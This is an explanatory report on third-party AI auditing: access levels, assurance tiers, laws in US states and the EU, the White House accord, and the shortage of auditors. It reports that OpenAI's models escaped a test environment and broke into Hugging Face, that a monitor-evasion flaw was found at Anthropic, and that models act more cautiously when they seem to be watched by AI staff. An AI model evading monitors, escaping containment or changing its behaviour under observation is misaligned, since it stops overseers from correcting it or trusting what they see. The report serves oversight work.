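# The AI auditor profession and the choice between nonprofit and for-profit auditors

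## What is an AI audit, and who can carry one out?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria, by a body that neither built the system nor uses it. The auditor reports a conclusion that other people can rely on. Older industries have long had similar checks. Accountants examine the books of listed companies for investors who cannot see them, and laboratories test consumer products for shoppers who could not test them at home. People outside an AI company face the same problem, because much of what they would need to know about a model's safety is confidential, and most of them could not interpret it if it were public. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude that openness alone cannot earn trust in AI, and they point to the mixed record of industries that assess themselves.

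Interest in such audits grew quickly in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. But nobody has settled what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026).

### Audits, evaluations and certificates

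An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, though people often use the word as a synonym for "audit." For example, a laboratory's finding that a model can write working malware is an evaluation result. It becomes evidence in an audit when an auditor compares it with a criterion, such as the developer's promise not to release a model with that ability without certain safeguards, and reports whether the developer kept the promise.

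Certification is a formal statement that a person, product or organisation meets a standard. An audit can lead to a certificate, but it can also end in a list of faults. Assurance is how much justified confidence the auditor's conclusion gives people who cannot check for themselves. Two auditors may both report that they found no dangerous behaviour, but the report gives much more assurance if the auditor spent two years inside the company than if they spent three weeks typing questions into a chatbot.

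Companies test their own AI systems, and some have internal audit departments with a degree of independence from the product teams. Brundage and colleagues still consider those departments too close to the company to give credible assurance on their own. Customers run checks too. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a 2020 account of how to validate vendors' radiology software, in which a radiologist and a data scientist together read every case the AI got wrong. Customers have good reason to be strict, but they test for their own purposes and owe the public no report. Only a third-party audit, carried out by a body that neither makes nor uses the system, fits the definition above.

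### A hiring tool and a frontier developer

The word "audit" covers two jobs that have little in common in practice. An application audit examines an AI system in one particular use. If an employer uses software to rank job applicants, an auditor might measure the demographic parity gap, the difference between the software's average predictions for two groups. If the software recommends 60 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women, the gap is 15 percentage points. Davis and colleagues describe a case from 2021 in which outside researchers audited the hiring platform Pymetrics. The researchers cooperated with the company to get information, and they examined only one product because they lacked access to the others.

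Auditing a frontier developer's safety practices requires access to the company's internal systems. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that changing one software setting made the agents' activity look as if it came from another source, so the monitors would probably miss it. METR judged that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure was unlikely to spot the flaw. Testing the public product could not have revealed it, though the pilot covered only a small part of the company.

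Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this contrast experimentally. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources: access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of the auditing network. Extra queries and computing power helped more than internal access in estimating the fairness gap of 1,650 small classifiers. But internal access was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. In a third task, detecting lies by four large language models, the first layer of internal access was crucial and more queries helped modestly. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, and those in the fairness task learned from synthetic data, so the direction of these results deserves more weight than their size. It makes sense that an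 auditor can often assess a hiring tool from plenty of records without seeing the model's internals, but needs internal access when deception is possible.

### The steps of a frontier audit

An audit starts with its scope, meaning which systems, risks and parts of the company the auditor will examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, to avoid what they call an abstraction error, in which a conclusion that is correct for one part is wrong for the whole. For example, a developer's main chatbot may be well guarded while an internal version with wider permissions is not. Its public interface may be secure while thieves could still reach the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

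A narrow scope can be deliberate. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then investigated from inside OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that three researchers had six days to answer seven questions the parties had agreed on beforehand. That may be enough to explain one incident, but it cannot show whether the company as a whole manages its risks well.

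An auditor can take the criteria for an audit from the law, international standards, good industry practice or the company's own promises. Promises are the easiest to audit but can be the least useful, since a company that promises almost nothing will pass. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. Brundage and colleagues concede that no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists yet for frontier AI in general.

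The parties then agree which models, documents, computer systems and staff the auditor may see, and under what security rules. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that access to people matters most, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. In the OpenAI case, the investigators could not query the main model involved in the break-in.

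To gather evidence, an auditor runs new tests, repeats a sample of the company's own, reads logs and records of decisions, and asks staff how things work in practice. The auditor also has to confirm that the model being tested is the one in use. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators at OpenAI asked for a more comprehensive set of transcripts when the first batch proved limited. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

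Before the report is final, the company can point out errors in the draft, add evidence that the auditor missed and respond to provisional findings. It should not be able to bargain over the conclusion, and Brundage and colleagues would put its objections on record so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. Charnock and colleagues mention a stronger protection for companies, an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade nervous companies to take part, but it would also let them block the reports that the public most needs.

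The conclusion should state what the auditor found, how confident they are, and what has to stay true for the finding to hold. A finding about one version of a model with one set of safety filters can go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse automatically when something important changes.

The parties are most likely to disagree over publication, the last step of an audit. A common plan is to give the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to a regulator, and to publish a summary or a redacted version. Charnock and colleagues would allow the company to remove sensitive information but leave editorial control with the evaluator, who would tell readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Amodei has likewise said that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law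 at Newcastle University, doubts that such limits will be kept; she told Krywko that politics and commerce would determine what gets redacted. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, a far wider right than Charnock and colleagues recommend.

### How far inside the auditor can see

Researchers sort access to a model by depth. The usual terms come from software testing, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, added a fourth:

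- With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the system and studies what comes back.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, or some of its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works).
- White-box access opens the whole model. The auditor can inspect the weights and activations, calculate which small changes to an input would break the safeguards, and train the model further to see whether harmful abilities lie dormant.
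- Outside-the-box access covers the making and use of the system: source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

Casper and colleagues also describe a form of white-box access in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its weights.

They object to relying on black-box tests because a model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so rare failures slip through. The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model itself or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying fault. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that, in tests of released products, safeguards can hide what a model is able to do and limits on the number of queries may leave too few results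 for sound statistics.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs. Outputs are concrete evidence about the actual system, and an auditor can collect them repeatedly without knowing how the model works. This position is compatible with the view that audits need more than black-box access. But the paper's further claim, that black-box results are certain to match how the system behaves in practice, has not held up well. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models adapt their behaviour to who the user appears to be, and Krywko relates that they tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user, which makes the change harder to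 detect from outside.

### Four levels of assurance

Access, time and method all affect how convincing an audit is. Brundage and colleagues combine them in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table shows how they describe each level and when, as of January 2026, they thought it would be feasible.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape the auditor | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
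|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mainly black-box access to one system, with some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
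| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine any decision | The auditor can see all major training runs, and none above an agreed size is missing from the records | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Wholly new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

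Only AAL-1 was feasible when the proposal appeared. Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models commit sabotage to be one of the first examples of AAL-1. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these estimates very uncertain.

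The largest step on the scale is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor can catch carelessness and selective reporting but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. From AAL-3 upwards, the auditor tries to detect deception. It is doubtful that AAL-2 arrived on schedule. The METR pilot at Anthropic and the investigation at OpenAI had some of the inside access that the level requires, but the first lasted three weeks and the second six days, whereas AAL-2 takes months. The scale is also still a proposal, and several of the people who proposed it work for organisations that could expect to carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the certification company UL Solutions.

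### Who the auditors are, and who picks and pays them

Four kinds of organisation do this work or could do it:

- A specialist nonprofit, such as METR or Transluce, has testing and studying AI models as its main purpose and no shareholders to pay.
- A government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examines models on behalf of the state, often before their release.
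- A specialist company sells a particular skill, for instance penetration testing, in which experts attack a client's systems to find the weak points.
- An accounting or certification firm has long practice in checking organisations or products against standards, and for frontier AI it would probably need technical partners.

Few people in any of them can yet do the most demanding frontier work. One audit may also involve more than one kind of body. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, divide an audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence, and they compare how nine American industry regimes assign those tasks. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three tasks. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

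Debates about auditor independence often conflate three questions: what legal form the auditor has, who pays it, and who chooses it. The word "nonprofit" describes only the legal form. A company can choose and pay a nonprofit to audit it, while a for-profit firm can be assigned by a regulator and paid from a common fund. Even a government auditor could be funded partly by industry. Stein and colleagues suggest paying for AI safety institutes and outside auditors from a mix of public budgets and industry fees.

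AI developers often choose and pay their own auditors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws on earlier research to point out that many supposedly external assessments were hybrids, in which the developer selected and paid the assessor, set the scope and perhaps could veto the publication of bad results. This is a clear conflict of interest, but evidence of its practical effects has to come from industries with a longer record. While audits are voluntary, even an unpaid auditor depends on the company, because it needs the company to grant access and may hope to get access again the next year.

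Much of the published work on AI audits does not involve an outside auditor. The best count is in an August 2026 review by Davis and colleagues. They searched for audits of system integration, meaning how an AI model works with other components, other systems and the people around it, and kept 58 of 4,259 documents. Most of the audits in those documents lacked an external, independent auditor, more than half of the documents specified no auditor role, and fewer than 5 percent referred to an established standard or certification. The review also reports that nearly 75 percent took an internal approach, but that figure may be unreliable. It almost exactly matches the share of documents that do not discuss outside vendors (25.9 percent do), and a document can leave out vendors without describing an internal audit.

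Davis and colleagues conclude that these "audits" resemble evaluations more than formal audits. About two-thirds of the documents propose a method rather than apply an existing one, so when a document names no auditor, sometimes that is only because nobody has carried out the audit yet. The searches covered mainly academic databases and ended in November 2024, well before METR's staff first worked inside a frontier developer.

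## Which laws and agreements now call for outside AI auditors?

As of December 2026, only one American law, enacted by Illinois in July 2026, requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and its audits do not start until 2028. California and Virginia passed measures about the auditors themselves in the same year, but these do not require anyone to hire one. Six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. The European Union combines voluntary commitments with checks on certain products. New York City's law on hiring tools and the EU's Digital Services Act for large online platforms were the first to require outside audits of algorithms, but neither was designed for frontier developers.

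### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires yearly third-party safety audits of AI models. The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026) single out the yearly audit as the significant step beyond those laws.

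The duty applies to "large frontier developers." These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a very powerful model and little revenue would therefore not need an audit.

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to release a transparency report with each new model. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised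 cyberattack. The audit clause refers only to section 10, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the whole Act. The duties to report incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, but an auditor would still look at how the company handles incidents, because the framework has to cover that.

Developers set most of the criteria themselves, so the audit has the usual weakness of checking a company against its own promises. For example, a developer may promise in its framework to add safeguards to any model that scores above some threshold in tests of whether it can help someone make biological weapons. The Act sets no threshold, so the auditor has little basis for failing a company whose threshold is too lenient.

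Any firm or nonprofit can do the audit if it has "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. The state does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards," which in accounting means a settled body of rules. Frontier AI has no such rules yet, so the first auditors will largely have to work out for themselves what the phrase means.

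The developer chooses the auditor and pays it. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the Act does not define "financial interest," limit how many years an auditor may serve, or restrict what else the auditor may sell to the same client. A firm that earned ten times its audit fee from consulting for the developer could argue that a contract for services is not a financial interest. The auditor must, however, list its staff's conflicts of interest in the report, which gives readers some protection.

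The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The access clause does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the models. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a reluctant developer might offer little more than supervised access to documents.

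In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the cuts.

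The two state offices can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply to them. Another clause exempts unredacted reports from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to hold some. But the audit clause does not guarantee that the state will see the full result of an audit it requires. That seems a serious weakness, because officials would have to rely on the company to judge which findings are too sensitive to show them.

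A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. An unfavourable report could help the attorney general's case, but it does not by itself trigger a penalty or stop the company from releasing models. The company does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

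The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. A company that crosses the threshold after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The Act sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so the first public reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit in the meantime.

### California and Virginia: rules for auditors, with no duty to hire one

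California's governor approved two companion bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of state-designated auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors. Neither bill requires AI companies to commission audits.

According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. Companies, nonprofits and universities can apply. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks and explain their methods, have enough technical experts, and are free from control by the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, as long as its fees do not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading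 reports and poor cybersecurity. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will have a say in who qualifies to assess it.

An earlier version of the bill gave companies a strong reason to hire these organisations. Under that version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer sued over an injury or property damage would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, and the person suing would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case. Legislators also dropped plans for a new AI standards commission. Removing the presumption was probably wise, since it would have rewarded companies for finding the most lenient certifier. But without it, developers have much less reason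 to pay for an assessment that the law does not require.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors' conduct. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. This means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for an AI system to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A voluntary test of a model's hacking ability would probably not need a registered auditor, unless it also served to check compliance with a California law. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, overstates the law when it says that the ban applies to any AI audit and that the two California laws create a licensing process.

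Registration is also much easier than getting a licence. The auditor supplies contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and a written procedure that names the standards it applies. It does not have to pass an exam, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules on independence are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor cannot assess a system that it helped to design or run. Anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. Nobody on the team may seek a job with the company during the audit, but they may accept one the day after it ends. Legislators removed a 12-month wait for such jobs that was in an earlier version of the bill.

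The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The report must disclose its limits, such as evidence the auditor could not see. Members of the public, including the auditor's employees, can report misconduct through the agency's website. The law sets no fines of its own, but an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after a chance to correct the problem, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general.

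The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's existing standards as meeting its requirements on independence and the content of reports. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Accounting firms therefore don't have to learn a second set of rules, but a specialist such as METR would have to learn the new ones to do covered audits.

Registration fees could also be a problem for small auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law caps registration fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower estimate, each would pay $100,000 a year. The agency may charge less, but the state would then have to cover the difference.

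Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how Virginia could license independent AI auditors and to recommend legislation. HB 797 itself places no duties on developers or auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

These laws' timetables do not fit together well. Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028, the day California's criteria for IVOs are due and a year before California's ban on unregistered auditors begins. The Illinois law also does not require developers to choose an auditor from California's lists.

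### The White House accord

If the companies keep their word, they will hire auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence sooner than under any of the state laws. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.

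*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the two-page accord. The company runs internal controls on its models' abilities and behaviour, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" then assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

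The September text set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The White House set no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing a contract.

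Even the auditor's task is unclear. In September it was to assess whether the company's controls were working. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the December wording, which says the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety." An auditor of controls might check whether the company's alarms go off when a model tries to break into another system, while someone monitoring the models would watch for the break-ins directly, which requires continuous access and probably a larger technical staff.

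The phrase "auditor or evaluator" adds to the uncertainty, because a company could hire a laboratory to run one set of tests and count those as its outside check. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related forms of outside assessment, and warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still notoriously hard to build.

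The reported terms also leave out most of what the Illinois law at least addresses. They do not define independence or competence, or specify who pays, what the auditor may see, how often it should report, or whether the public will learn the result. The board committee receives the auditor's findings, but the accord sets no penalty if the committee ignores them. The companies are also to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so in December an auditor may have no agreed criteria to work with.

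The accord could still have some practical value. Meta and Nvidia have now made the same public promise as Anthropic and OpenAI, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Mascellino adds that the accord allows for the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not enacted an audit requirement, but two House proposals are relevant. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development processes. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI backs the bill. Embedded evaluators could find a fault before a model's release, whereas an auditor under the Illinois law may arrive months later. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change how companies behave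 without other tools, including a duty for companies to fix the deficiencies testers find. Neither the Illinois law nor the accord includes an enforceable duty of that kind.

The other proposal is the draft Great American AI Act, which a bipartisan pair of House members released in June 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* says it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. If Congress passed such a bar in 2027, it would still be in force when the Illinois audits were due to begin. Unless the federal law had its own audit requirement, the only state mandate for frontier audits could lapse before any audits were done under it.

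Illinois's Act lets developers comply by following designated federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the Act's or stricter. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify because it imposes no requirements.

The administration has also threatened to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold some federal grants. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported in June 2026, before Pritzker signed SB 315, that the White House had given no sign of carrying out either threat.

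### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats general-purpose models separately from AI systems in high-risk uses. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. The Act does not require outsiders to do the evaluation. The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act.

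Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk in question, experience testing models and adequate information security. The commitment is tied to a model's risk assessment, not to a yearly schedule. The company finds the evaluators and would normally pay them.

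A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it could give companies a reason to search half-heartedly.

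The developer reports the results to the European Commission's AI Office. The Code asks it to publish only a summary, and only if that is needed to deal with systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Meta, which signed the White House accord, declined to sign the Code in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

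The AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk uses, to check that a system meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. The provider can usually do this itself, including for AI used in hiring, education and credit scoring. A hiring tool that needs an outside audit in New York City therefore does not need one under the Act.

A notified body, an organisation that an EU state designates to check products, has to step in mainly in two situations:

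- Biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, need one unless the provider has fully applied official EU standards or specifications.
- AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, needs one where the law for that product requires it.

The provider generally chooses the notified body and pays its fees, though the body must be independent of the provider. The certificate lasts at most four years for biometric systems and five for AI in regulated products, after which the provider can apply to renew it. The Act does not require publication of the full assessment. But where the law requires a certificate, a provider that cannot get one may not lawfully sell the system, which is a much stronger consequence than in Illinois.

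These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

### The measures compared

| Measure and timing | Who is checked, on what and how often | Who can do it | Who pays | What becomes public | If something goes wrong |
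|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315; audits from 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers, yearly, on their safety frameworks and disclosures | A competent third party; no financial interest either way | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million; no automatic penalty for a bad report |
| California SB 813; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Nobody has to be audited | Auditors that the state designates as IVOs | The assessed company may pay | No duty to publish individual audits | An IVO can lose its designation |
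| California AB 1405; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Nobody has to be audited; the rules apply to audits of compliance with state law | Registered auditors, with a separate route for accountants | The audited company may pay | The register, but not the audit reports | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| Virginia HB 797; enacted in 2026 | Nobody; the state is studying how to license auditors | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | No penalties |
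| White House accord; auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Six signatories, on their internal controls; no set frequency | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, undefined | Unspecified | Unspecified | No legal penalty |
| EU Code of Practice; published in July 2025 | Signatories' models with systemic risk, as part of their risk assessment | Qualified external evaluators, if the company can find them | Normally the developer | A summary, where needed | Fines for breaking the AI Act, but not for breaking the Code alone |
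| EU AI Act, high-risk systems; 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 under the May 2026 agreement | Some biometric systems and regulated products, before sale and at renewal | A notified body; most other providers assess themselves | The provider | No duty to publish the full assessment | No certificate, no lawful sale |

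## How many qualified AI auditors are there, and how many are needed?

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people outside frontier AI companies work full time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. That is probably enough for a short yearly audit of each leading developer. Deep audits lasting most of a year would need several times as many people.

### The frontier workforce

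Most qualified AI auditors work for a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which mainly tests whether models deceive people, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had far fewer resources.

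There is little sign of rapid growth since then. METR had 35 staff in August, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. In late November, METR listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus its leaders and policy team. The AI Security Institute's *About* page gave the same figures in June as Brundage and colleagues had in January. In an August job advert, the institute wrote that its cyber and autonomous systems team would have to move faster and deliver more complex evaluations over the next year.

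Apollo is expanding its product business as well as its evaluations. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and cited fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes a new office in San Francisco and a product called Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents. Some of Apollo's new staff will build and sell Watcher.

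METR has 35 people, Apollo has at most 20, and the institute has about 100. Roughly two-thirds of these 155 or so people work for the British government, so a developer that needs an auditor for Illinois or the White House accord will have to look mainly among the rest.

Even fewer people have carried out a whole audit. Most evaluators test models and have little experience of examining a company's records, controls and decisions. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post about its early access to OpenAI's models, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything. It has since worked inside developers, but its staff still spend much of their time researching how to measure what AI can do.

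### Application auditors

Auditors of hiring tools, credit-scoring software and similar systems are more numerous, though the available counts are rough. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), estimated that 524 firms in the UK sold AI assurance goods or services and employed 12,572 people. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance. Because the total covers goods, it can include a company that sells bias-detection software but has never audited anyone.

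If one in ten of those employees carried out third-party audits, the UK alone would have about 1,250 application auditors, several times the number of frontier evaluators worldwide. One in ten is a guess, but even at half that share, the UK would have more application auditors than the world has frontier evaluators.

Some of these people could help with frontier audits. Someone who has audited a hiring tool knows how to draw a sample, document evidence and write a conclusion that a hostile reader can check. They could examine whether a frontier developer followed its own release procedure, but they probably could not judge whether a model had deliberately underperformed in a test, because that takes experience with how models are trained.

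### Why qualified people are scarce

Frontier audits require both technical skill and an understanding of a company's internal governance. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says very few people can answer questions about both (quoted in Irwin 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*). Conventional security auditing is a partial exception because it is a mature business, and some leading developers already pay for it. But Brundage and colleagues consider AI-specific security work, such as checking how well model weights are protected, far less developed.

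Pay is another obstacle, although METR's experience suggests it is not the main one. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advert offered $250,000 to $450,000 in March, and by August its highest advertised salary was $503,000. Its *Careers* page promises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI laboratories. For comparison, Stein and colleagues used a salary of $122,000 for a cybersecurity analyst in the nuclear industry. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says METR can raise the money it needs and would like to be many times larger, but cannot find enough people.

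Other auditors may not be able to match those offers. The whole estimated fee for an AAL-1 audit, the lightest kind, would pay for about one METR researcher for a year. A nonprofit also can't offer shares, which at a fast-growing laboratory can be worth more than the salary.

A second difficulty is that many of the best-qualified people used to work at the companies that need auditing and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Former employees of private companies may not be able to sell their shares quickly. Waiting periods, such as the 12 months in California's law, temporarily exclude more candidates. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow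 technical task. That seems a sensible compromise, as long as they do not assess their own past work.

Some of the most sensitive work also requires security clearance. Stein and colleagues note that public bodies have clearances and legal mandates, whereas a private auditor's access can depend on whether its staff are cleared. This could matter for tests of whether a model helps people build nuclear or biological weapons. For example, a biologist on the auditor's staff might have the right expertise but lack the clearance to see the evidence.

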